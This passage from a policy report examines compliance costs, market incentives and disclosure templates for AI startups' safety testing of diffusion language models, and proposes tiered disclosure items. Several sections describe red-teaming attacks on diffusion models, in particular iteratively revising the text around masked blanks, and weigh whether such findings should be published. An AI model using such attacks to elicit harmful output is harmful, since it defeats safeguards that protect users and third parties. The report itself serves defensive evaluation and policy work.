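The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives an itemised estimate, based on a draft of the Act that was much stricter than the final rules for ordinary models. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the total comes to about €824,000:

- **Internal testing, €362,500.** This pays five extra employees for three months, on San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to about €425,000 a year.
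- **External testing, about €101,000.** The organisation consulted experts and looked at the price of audits in other regulated industries.
- **Documentation and a quality management system, €360,000.** This comes from a European Commission study of high-risk AI systems in 2021.

The Future Society calls these costs negligible because they are 1.34% of the total investment in such a model, and only 0.07% for one trained with 10^26 FLOP. But its investment figure of about €61 million includes €41 million for a year's labour, which it calculated as half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A startup with ten employees spends far less on labour. If it spent €3 million in total on a model, the same €824,000 in costs would be 27% of its budget.

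However, most of these costs would not apply to an ordinary model, because the final Act does not require external tests or a quality management system for it. The remaining cost is documentation, which the Commission's study estimated at €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk system.

American estimates usually multiply hours by wages. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes how economists working for California estimated the cost of a privacy risk assessment. After talking to people in industry, they allowed 120 hours for the first year and multiplied this by $56.40, the average hourly wage of an office worker, a compliance officer and a lawyer, to get $6,768 per company. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant instead, which would raise the cost to $17,760 at a market rate of $148 an hour. If a startup also needed 120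 hours for the roughly 3,000 words of the EU's documentation form, it would pay about the same.

The number of hours is the weak point. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours for the California assessment. These estimates are poor evidence because the chatbots had no company's records to work from, but official estimates can be far off too. A 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

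A much larger figure, 17%, appears in arguments against AI regulation. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives it as the amount compliance adds to the cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies it to development costs under the EU AI Act, alongside a maximum of €400,000 per system or model. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) traces it to a 2021 paper and presents it as an upper limit. The Act's rules for general-purpose models did not yet exist in 2021, so the figure is a poor guide to what a company like Inception would pay to document a model.

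### What the tests cost

Testing a language model can be cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects measured costs, mostly for capability tests. In 2022, running a commercial model through HELM, a set of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees. Researchers later found they could cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

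Safety testers can't always use this shortcut. A hundred well-chosen questions may be enough to rank models, but if a model answers a hundred questions without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below about 3%.

An unusual design also requires more tests. Mercury has four levels of reasoning effort, each with or without the low-delay option, which makes eight combinations. Sending 3,000 harmful requests to each combination would take 24 million tokens, if each request and its answer together used 1,000. This would cost only $1,800 even at $75 per million tokens, the price Hugging Face gives for the output of Claude Opus 4.1. A search that revised each request 20 times would cost up to $36,000. Inception would pay less because it runs its own model, but someone would still have to design the tests and check a sample of the answers.

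Testing agents costs more because each task takes many steps. One run of Online Mind2Web, a test of 300 website tasks, costs between $5 and $1,610 depending on the model and the software around it. Results also vary between runs. On another test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. Eight runs of Online Mind2Web at each of Mercury's eight settings would cost between $320 and about $103,000. Testing whether a browsing agent obeys hidden instructions on a web page could cost a similar amount.

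*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities in the most advanced models costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. For a startup whose models are far less advanced, a basic set of refusal tests costs less than the paperwork, but repeated tests of an agent could cost more than it can easily afford.

### What happened to small firms under the GDPR

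These are all estimates made in advance. The effects of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, have been measured since it took effect in 2018. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper by Janßen and colleagues, who found that the law "induced the exit of about a third of available apps" from Google's app store. The benefit consumers got from apps, beyond what they paid, also fell by about a third.

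A small AI company, too, will give up on a product when the fixed cost of complying exceeds what it expects to earn, but the size of the effect probably won't be the same. The GDPR regulates how a company collects and uses personal data, so many developers had to change their products. A developer with a little-used free app also loses almost nothing by withdrawing it. A startup that has spent $330,000 on a training run is unlikely to abandon the model over a form that costs $7,000 to $18,000, though it might if the law also required tests costing several hundred thousand euros.

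Uncertainty about compliance costs can do as much harm as the costs themselves. HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back* describes PerceptIn, a startup that made self-driving vehicles. It had budgeted for ordinary items such as a safety driver and a waterproof camera, but could not work out what else it would need because the rules in China were so unclear. A short, fixed list of disclosure questions would at least avoid that uncertainty.

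The European Commission has accepted that disproportionate costs could keep smaller companies out of the AI market, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to reduce the burden by running tests and compiling transparency reports. They suggest that some rules should take effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes how small companies already use automated tools to check whether they comply with the EU AI Act, because they often lack legal expertise. But a company without that expertise would also struggle to notice when the tool is wrong.

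### Findings that help attackers

Some safety results are dangerous to publish. If Inception had found Mo and colleagues' attack on Mercury Edit 2 first and published the exact passages to place around the blanks, anyone could have used them before the company had a fix.

A company can instead publish the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate, but withhold the passages. It can also fix the problem before publishing, as is normal for software flaws. Silence would protect Inception less than it seems, because academics already publish attacks on open diffusion models, and similar attacks work on its product.

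The reply has two problems. Even a general description shows attackers where to look, and a company may be unable to fix a weakness quickly if it comes from the way the model generates text. Leaving out the passages makes the result harder to check. Outsiders would have to trust the company's figure or repeat the search, unless the company gave a few evaluators the passages in confidence.

### Why good sellers might disclose anyway

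The market can also reward disclosure. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers with good products will reveal their quality even if no law requires it, and that most other sellers will then have to do the same. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this argument, known as unravelling.

Suppose five startups have models with safety grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Buyers will pay $100,000 per grade, and they know there is one model of each grade but not which is which. If nobody discloses, buyers pay every startup for the average grade, 3. The startup with grade 5 can earn more by proving its grade. Once it does, the average among the remaining startups falls to 2.5, which gives the startup with grade 4 more reason to disclose too.

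| Grades still silent | What buyers pay each silent startup | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 to 4 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 to 3 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 and 2 | $150,000 | $50,000 |

In the end only the startup with grade 1 is silent, and buyers correctly take its silence as a sign of the worst grade.

By this reasoning, a customer should assume the worst about Mercury 3 because Inception has published no safety results for it. But Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the argument, and several don't hold for AI startups.

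One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. If it costs $120,000, the startups with grades 5 and 4 still disclose, but the one with grade 3 would spend $120,000 to gain $100,000, so it stays silent. A company with ten times the sales would gain ten times as much from each step and pay the same fixed cost, so even grade 2 would be worth disclosing. High fixed costs therefore also weaken the market's pressure on small companies to disclose. Dranove and Jin add that if cost is the only reason companies stay silent, forcing them all to disclose can cost more than the information is worth.

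Buyers must also be able to check the claims and compare them on a single scale. Inception's terms make checking legally risky. Safety has no single scale, because a diffusion model can resist older attacks and still fail against newer ones.

An independent tester can help with this. According to Dranove and Jin, many people credit good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* with helping Japanese carmakers enter the American market in the 1970s. Startups are in a similar position, since few buyers know their names. But a seller that pays for its own rating can shop around for a generous one. This was a common criticism of the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

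### Do buyers notice silence?

Unravelling also depends on buyers being suspicious of a seller who says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game where one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Senders revealed good news and held back bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A developer who chooses a language model once a year gets very little such feedback.

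Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found partial unravelling in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, every low-fat salad dressing had one, while most of the fattier dressings did not. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and sales of the fattiest fell significantly when the law required labels on all of them. So shoppers had not fully worked out what the missing labels meant, even though fat is easy to measure and a label is cheap. Buyers of language models face a harder task, because they may not know which safety results to look for.

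### Startups that never ran the tests

The argument also assumes that sellers know their own quality and that buyers know this. Suppose there are ten startups, two with each grade, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The tested startups with grades 3, 4 and 5 disclose. Those with grades 1 and 2 keep quiet, and buyers can't tell them apart from the five that never ran a test. The average grade of these seven is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6. A startup that knows its model has the worst grade therefore gets about $257,000 instead of $100,000.

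A law could require companies to publish any results they have, but this can discourage testing. Buyers would then know that a startup that published nothing had not tested, and would pay it as if its grade were the average, 3. A startup that tested would be paid the same on average, but would also bear the cost of the tests. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. Requiring startups to say only whether they have tested would have much the same effect, because buyers would assume the worst about a startup that tested but withheld its results.

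On the broader reading of the EU Act, ordinary providers have this same incentive not to test, since they must record any evaluation results but don't have to run safety tests. The incentive is weaker than it would be if the results were published, because only officials see them, but a company worried about regulators can still avoid having bad results to record by not testing.

Testing becomes worthwhile again if buyers set a minimum standard. If they buy only from startups that can prove a grade of 4 or 5, a startup that doesn't test sells nothing, while one that does has a two-in-five chance of making a sale. Testing also helps a startup find and fix problems, a benefit the example leaves out.

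### Harm to people who are not customers

Buyers pay for safety that protects them. A company that runs a support chatbot would pay for a model that doesn't insult its customers, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger write fraudulent emails.

Suppose a weakness costs a startup's customers $10,000 a year and other people $500,000. The customers would pay at most $10,000 a year to have it fixed. If finding and fixing it costs $50,000 a year, the startup would lose money by doing so, even though the total harm is about ten times the cost. Publishing the weakness would not change this, since customers could still prefer the cheaper model. Some might even choose it because it refuses fewer requests.

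Disclosure can still help the people at risk, since journalists, regulators and potential victims can use the information to pressure the company. But the startup has no sales incentive to disclose it.

### What prompts companies to disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies selling mainly to businesses were more open than the rest. Those four companies, IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon, average 68 points, and the other nine average about 29. Business customers can write questions into a contract, and they have to answer to customers of their own. But the pattern is not reliable, since Amazon scored below average and Inception has said nothing about safety. Large customers can also get their answers privately, which doesn't help anyone else.

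Cloud marketplaces have more bargaining power than most customers, because a startup needs them to reach large companies. They could refuse to list a model that has no published safety results. Microsoft and Amazon evidently don't require such results, since both offer Inception's models.

Public rankings can quickly get companies to disclose more. For the 2024 index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This information earned AI21 and Writer about half of their points. Not all of the gains lasted. AI21 disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP for training but gave no figure in 2025, although it still scored far above its 2023 level. The five largest American developers in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest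 that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The index does not cover Inception, so it has no rank to protect.

Investors have reason to want tests, because a serious incident could ruin a startup. But they can see the results privately before they invest, and publishing the method could reduce the value of their stake.

Reputation is often a key motive for safety measures where regulation is still unsettled, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). It probably weighs less on a startup that few people have heard of, at least until something goes wrong. Even famous companies don't always respond to it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question the company.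 Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure about training data, training compute or how people use the models. The law is the obvious alternative, but companies tend to disclose little beyond what a rule requires. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. The Code's form has no question about decoding, so signing is unlikely to lead a startup to describe it.

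## What should accompany the release of a new architecture?

Neither the EU's form nor the market gives a startup much reason to describe its decoding process. Voluntary reporting templates could fill this gap. Several organisations have published them, but none of the templates described below has an entry for the number of denoising steps or the order in which a model fills in its tokens.

### Existing templates and proposals

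Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Their examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. These programs output a label or a score, so they have no decoding process to document. The template covers the training method, intended uses and test results for different groups of people, but developers decide how much detail to give.

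Disclosure can be uneven, as Google's model card for DiffusionGemma shows. It gives almost all the decoding settings, including a limit of 48 denoising steps per block of 256 tokens, a temperature that falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4, and the exact conditions for stopping early. At the advertised 15 to 20 tokens per pass, a block takes only about 13 to 17 of the 48 allowed steps.

The card also gives the rule for how many tokens the sampler keeps at once. It keeps the tokens the network predicts with the most confidence, as long as a bound on their mutual information stays below 0.1. Mutual information measures how much one token reveals about another. In the example of "New York" and "Los Angeles", where the first word determines the second, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The sampler would therefore not fill both blanks in the same step, and readers can tell from the threshold that Google guards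 against mismatched pairs.

The card is much vaguer about safety. Google writes that the model "produced minimal policy violations" with safety filters off, but doesn't give the violation rates or the number of requests. It names the sampler used for the capability scores but not the one used for the safety results. It also leaves out the training loss.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists 28 criteria, most of which a company can meet partly or fully. The company must report the number of questions, the grading method, the safeguards that were on and the uncertainty in the score, among other things. For full credit, it must also give sampling parameters, such as temperature, and limits on time or tokens. Outsiders can grade existing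 documents against these criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models with the standard.

The number of denoising steps is arguably a sampling parameter, but a company could easily overlook it. McCaslin and colleagues also want results under alternative conditions, and note that a change in sampling is typically not enough. This is reasonable if only the temperature changes, but for a diffusion model, a second run with 16 steps instead of 64 could be the most useful comparison in the report. None of their 28 criteria covers the training objective.

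Government bodies have focused on capability tests. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, advises testers to record the temperature, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and whether safeguards were on. But its advice does not cover refusal tests, which researchers used to show that decoding affects safety.

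*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects published test results and flags missing information. For an ordinary test, it requires only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Even so, 96.5% of about 50,000 results lacked at least one required field. On 180 model-test combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the fields and developers filled in none. Adding a line for denoising steps to a template will not be enough to make companies report them if they already leave out the temperature.

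For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues checked whether companies described the learning objective at every stage of training and whether they published a log of changes to the model, but they had no indicator for decoding.

Some developers have proposed disclosure rules. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* recommended rules for the largest developers only, with exemptions to avoid burdening startups. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reported that one possible threshold was $100 million in annual revenue. A later framework from Anthropic (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish their testing methods, their results and their models' limits.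 Outside evaluators would see more, but could not reveal confidential details such as the architecture.

| Template or proposal | Training objective | Decoding | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Room for the training method | No specific entry | Results for different groups of people |
| STREAM | No entry | Sampling parameters and resource limits | Chemical and biological benchmarks, in detail |
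| International Network | No entry | Temperature, reasoning effort and serving setup | Capability tests, not refusal tests |
| Evaluation Cards | No entry | Temperature and maximum length | Any published result, with gaps flagged |
| Transparency index (2025) | Every stage | No entry | Tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | No entry | No entry | Four catastrophic risks, large developers only |

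### What to say about training and decoding

No standards body has adopted the seven items proposed here. They are inferred from the experiments on open diffusion models, the gaps in the templates and the limits of testing a closed model from outside.

A startup should state the training objective at every stage, including safety training. For a diffusion model, it should explain what the network was trained to predict, how the company chose which tokens to mask, and whether any part of a reply could be masked. The last detail matters because ordinary refusal training did little for LLaDA, while training on randomly masked answers worked well. A company that converted someone else's model should name the original.

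One or two sentences per stage would be enough for the public on release day. Startups could give regulators and outside evaluators the exact loss weighting in confidence.

The company should also describe the decoding process, including the order in which the model writes tokens, how many it fills in per step, whether it can revise them later, and the default settings. It should list the settings customers can change and say whether the service changes any automatically, for example when demand is high. These settings can make harmful answers more or less common, so downstream developers need the information before they choose a model. The exact rule for keeping tokens can stay confidential.

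Customers can't tell from a published range how many steps the model used for a particular answer. The service could report that number with each answer, as many services already do with the number of tokens. A researcher who got different answers at noon and at midnight could then check whether the number of steps had changed.

### What to say about safety tests

For each safety evaluation, the company should report how many requests it sent, how many harmful answers it got, the decoding settings, the maximum reply length and whether a filter was on. It should also report how often the model refused harmless requests at the same settings. The company should publish these figures on release day.

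Each rate also needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly but could plausibly score between 74% and 89% on similar questions.

Testing every combination of settings would be tedious, so the company could run a small trial on all of them and then a full test on the default and the least safe setting a customer can choose. The full test should use new requests. The International Network gives the same advice for capability tests and calls ignoring it one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

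Suppose a startup tests ten decoding rules, each on a different set of 100 harmful requests, and every rule has a true failure rate of 5%. There is a 72% chance that at least one rule will fail on 2% or fewer of its requests. If the startup chose that rule and published its trial score, it would report less than half the true failure rate without lying.

The company should also list the standard tests that it adapted or could not run, such as those that need an exact probability for a text. The list should include tests that run but give a misleading result, as when Dream produced almost no text. For each test, the company should explain what it changed and say whether the score is comparable with other models' scores. Downstream developers can then decide which tests to run themselves.

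"Not tested" should be an acceptable entry. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues already allow a company that tried no alternative test conditions to get full credit on that criterion if it explains why.

### Outside testers, known limits and later changes

If outsiders tested the model, the company should say who they were, who paid them, what access they had and how many requests they sent. If nobody did, it should say so. Outsiders should ideally test before release, when the company can still fix what they find. For findings too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent body, which then confirms them in a statement in the public report. The company should also tell other researchers whether its terms allow them to test the model.

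The company should describe known limits specifically enough for customers to act on them. A warning that "harmful answers are more common in fast mode" lets customers avoid that mode, while "the model may produce inaccurate content" applies to every language model and is too general to help. The company should publish these limits at release and add new ones as it finds them. If a weakness is easy to exploit, the company should warn affected customers privately before publishing it.

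Finally, customers need notice of changes. A new decoding rule should get a new version number, just as new weights do. The notice should list what changed and which safety tests the company repeated. The company should email it to downstream developers before the change, because few of them will check a web page every week.

### A completed example

Suppose a company with 30 employees sells access to a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. Its entries might look like the following, with invented figures and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

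| Item | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Main training: predict masked tokens, with a random masking rate. Instruction training: the same, with masks only in the reply. Refusal training: 60,000 examples, with masks anywhere in the reply. | Loss weighting and exact data mix, for regulators and outside evaluators |
| Decoding | Blocks of 256 tokens from left to right, in any order within a block. Standard mode takes 64 steps, or 32 when demand is high. Fast mode takes 16. Tokens never change once kept. Customers choose the mode and temperature. | Rule for choosing which tokens to keep, for the same recipients |
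| Safety tests | 1,000 plain harmful requests per setting, at the default temperature, with the filter off and replies of up to 512 tokens. Harmful answers: 6 with 64 steps (0.3–1.3%), 11 with 32 steps (0.6–2.0%), 21 with 16 steps (1.4–3.2%). With 64 steps, the model refused 45 of 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous. | Requests and answers, for outside evaluators |
| Attack designed for diffusion models | A program revised the text around the blanks for up to 20 rounds, in standard mode. It succeeded on 38 of 100 requests. The service does not let customers supply such text. | The passages that worked, for outside evaluators |
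| Adapted tests | The test for memorised personal data used a lower bound on each text's probability. The score is not comparable with those of autoregressive models. | Test code, for outside evaluators |
| Not tested | Replies over 512 tokens, languages other than English, use as a web-browsing agent, and help with biological weapons. | None |
| Outside testing | One firm, paid by the company, sent 300 plain harmful requests in standard mode before release and got no harmful answers. It had no access to drafts or weights. | Full report, for regulators and customers who ask |
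| Known limits | Fast mode gives more harmful answers. Written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. | Unfixed weaknesses, for affected customers and outside evaluators |
| Later changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the weights, filter or decoding, after repeating the safety tests. Same-day notice of urgent fixes. Old versions stay available for six months. | Details of urgent fixes, until they are in place |

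A customer can learn more from these entries than from any single score. The confidence intervals for 64 and 16 steps do not overlap, so fast mode is very probably less safe. A business that runs a homework helper could therefore use only standard mode.

The outside firm's result is compatible with the company's own, although it looks better. If the true failure rate is 0.6%, a tester who sends 300 requests has a 16% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

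The "not tested" row is also useful because a developer who wants the model to write long reports can see that nobody has tested replies of that length.

The row could also cost the company sales, because the company may look worse than a rival that says nothing about biological weapons or browsing agents. This problem would mostly disappear if cloud marketplaces required every company to fill in the same entries, because the rival would then have to run the test, write "not tested" as well, or give a false answer.

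### Will the items go out of date?

The critics have good evidence for this objection. According to Axios, Anthropic warned against rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". When Wan and colleagues revised their index for 2025, they kept only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged.

A disclosure form would stay useful for longer if it asked how the model produces its output instead of asking for the number of denoising steps. AI21's Jamba models have no denoising steps, and that question might not suit the next design either. For Jamba, the answer to the broader question is "one token at a time, from left to right". For a looped model, the answer would include the number of times each token passes through the layers, and for BDH-CQ, the number of internal updates the model makes before it gives an answer.

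General questions can miss what matters most about a design. With Jamba, the most important open question is whether the model still follows an early instruction after a very long text. Questions about decoding would not cover this, so the company would have to raise it under known limits or "not tested". Someone who understands the design therefore has to write the entries, or at least check them.

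The tests will become outdated fastest. An attack that fails today may succeed after someone improves it, so every result should include the date and the version of the test. Lawmakers could also require companies only to describe how the model works and how they tested it, and leave the list of tests to guidance that an agency can revise each year.

### Will companies fill it with boilerplate?

Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work teams have already done, and are not widely used. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage companies to game the system. A startup could copy a competitor's text, change the model's name, and still satisfy a careless reader.

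In the DiffusionGemma model card, Google gave exact numbers for the sampler, perhaps because people who run the model need them, but described the safety results with general praise. Both are in the same card, so neither a lack of staff nor the model card format explains the difference. A template that requires a count of harmful answers leaves less room for general praise.

McCaslin and colleagues took this approach when they replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answers. Wan and colleagues similarly stopped giving companies a point for saying that a language model is capable of "text generation".

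Companies can also publish the settings file from the test instead of describing the settings in words. Chlebus explains in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations* that the chipmaker NVIDIA has released such files with its models since Nemotron 3 Nano. The files include the prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules. A company that ran the test already has the file, so publishing it takes little extra work. For safety tests, the company would have to remove dangerous prompts first.

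A company could disclose all of this and still have run an easy test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are highly flawed. The 1,000 requests in the example could all be crude ones that any model would refuse. Publishing a few sample requests would help readers judge the test, and having an outside tester choose other requests would help more.

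### Do small models warrant the effort?

The best case for doing very little starts with the models people can already download. LLaDA and Dream are about the same size as the model in the example, and anyone can run them without a filter or train away their refusals. A criminal who wants a fraudulent email therefore gains almost nothing from a third model of similar ability. In a company of 30, filling in the form may also take time from the person who would otherwise fix the model. One of the companies that Wan and colleagues approached declined to take part because its team was too busy to prepare a report.

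On this view, a small company owes its customers a short, truthful statement. It could write: "This model fills in up to 16 tokens at a time. We have not tested how often it gives harmful answers." A customer who needs more information can ask for it, run its own tests or buy another model.

This argument is strong for deliberate misuse, but much weaker for people who never looked for harmful text. If a tutoring app gives a pupil dangerous advice about dieting, the pupil is still at risk even if LLaDA might have given the same advice. The pupil did not choose the model and has probably never heard of it.

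The best argument for demanding more concerns such people. Small models are cheap and fast, so developers can put them into many products, and a startup may reach millions of people through a few customers. If those products together received 10,000 harmful requests a day, the model in the example would give about 60 harmful answers a day in standard mode and 210 in fast mode. Unusual designs also have the least evidence behind them, and only the company can freely change the number of steps and examine the drafts.

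Supporters of this position would want the full set of tests, including an outside test, completed before release. Once customers have built products on a model, withdrawing it is expensive, and the company has a strong incentive to play down a bad result. The first companies to sell a new design may also set the norm for larger successors.

But requiring a startup's model to pass the full set of tests before release would be premature. Nobody has agreed on what that set should include for a diffusion model, and the attack that worked best on Mercury Edit 2 is only months old. Startups would have to wait for standards that may take years, while larger companies could afford to negotiate their own tests with regulators.

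### A version that grows with capability and reach

ISED recommends disclosure in proportion to a system's potential impact and risk. For new architectures, this could mean that every company completes a short set of entries and that more capable or more widely used models undergo more testing.

Every company would describe its training and decoding, list what it has and has not tested, and give notice of changes. This would take a small company perhaps a few days, mostly to agree on what to keep confidential. A company could still comply if it wrote "not tested" for every safety evaluation.

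A company whose model reached more people would have to replace some of those entries with results. It would test the least safe setting, try attacks designed for its type of model and pay for an outside test. The threshold could be a million monthly users, including people who use the model through other companies' products, though that figure is arbitrary. A startup may not know how many users its customers have, so its contracts would have to require customers to report rough numbers.

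If the model, at its strongest available setting, performed as well as models that large developers test for help with biological weapons, the startup would have to run such tests too and report them as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. This is compatible with Anthropic's exemption for small developers as long as their models are weak. Anthropic writes that a threshold based on capability may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

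The 30-person company would begin with the short set. If a tutoring app with two million pupils then adopted its model, the company would pass the threshold for reach without changing anything. It might get three months to test long replies, try further attacks and arrange a larger outside test. Pupils would be using a model with known gaps in its testing during those months, so the company could turn off fast mode for that customer and limit replies to 512 tokens, the longest it has tested.
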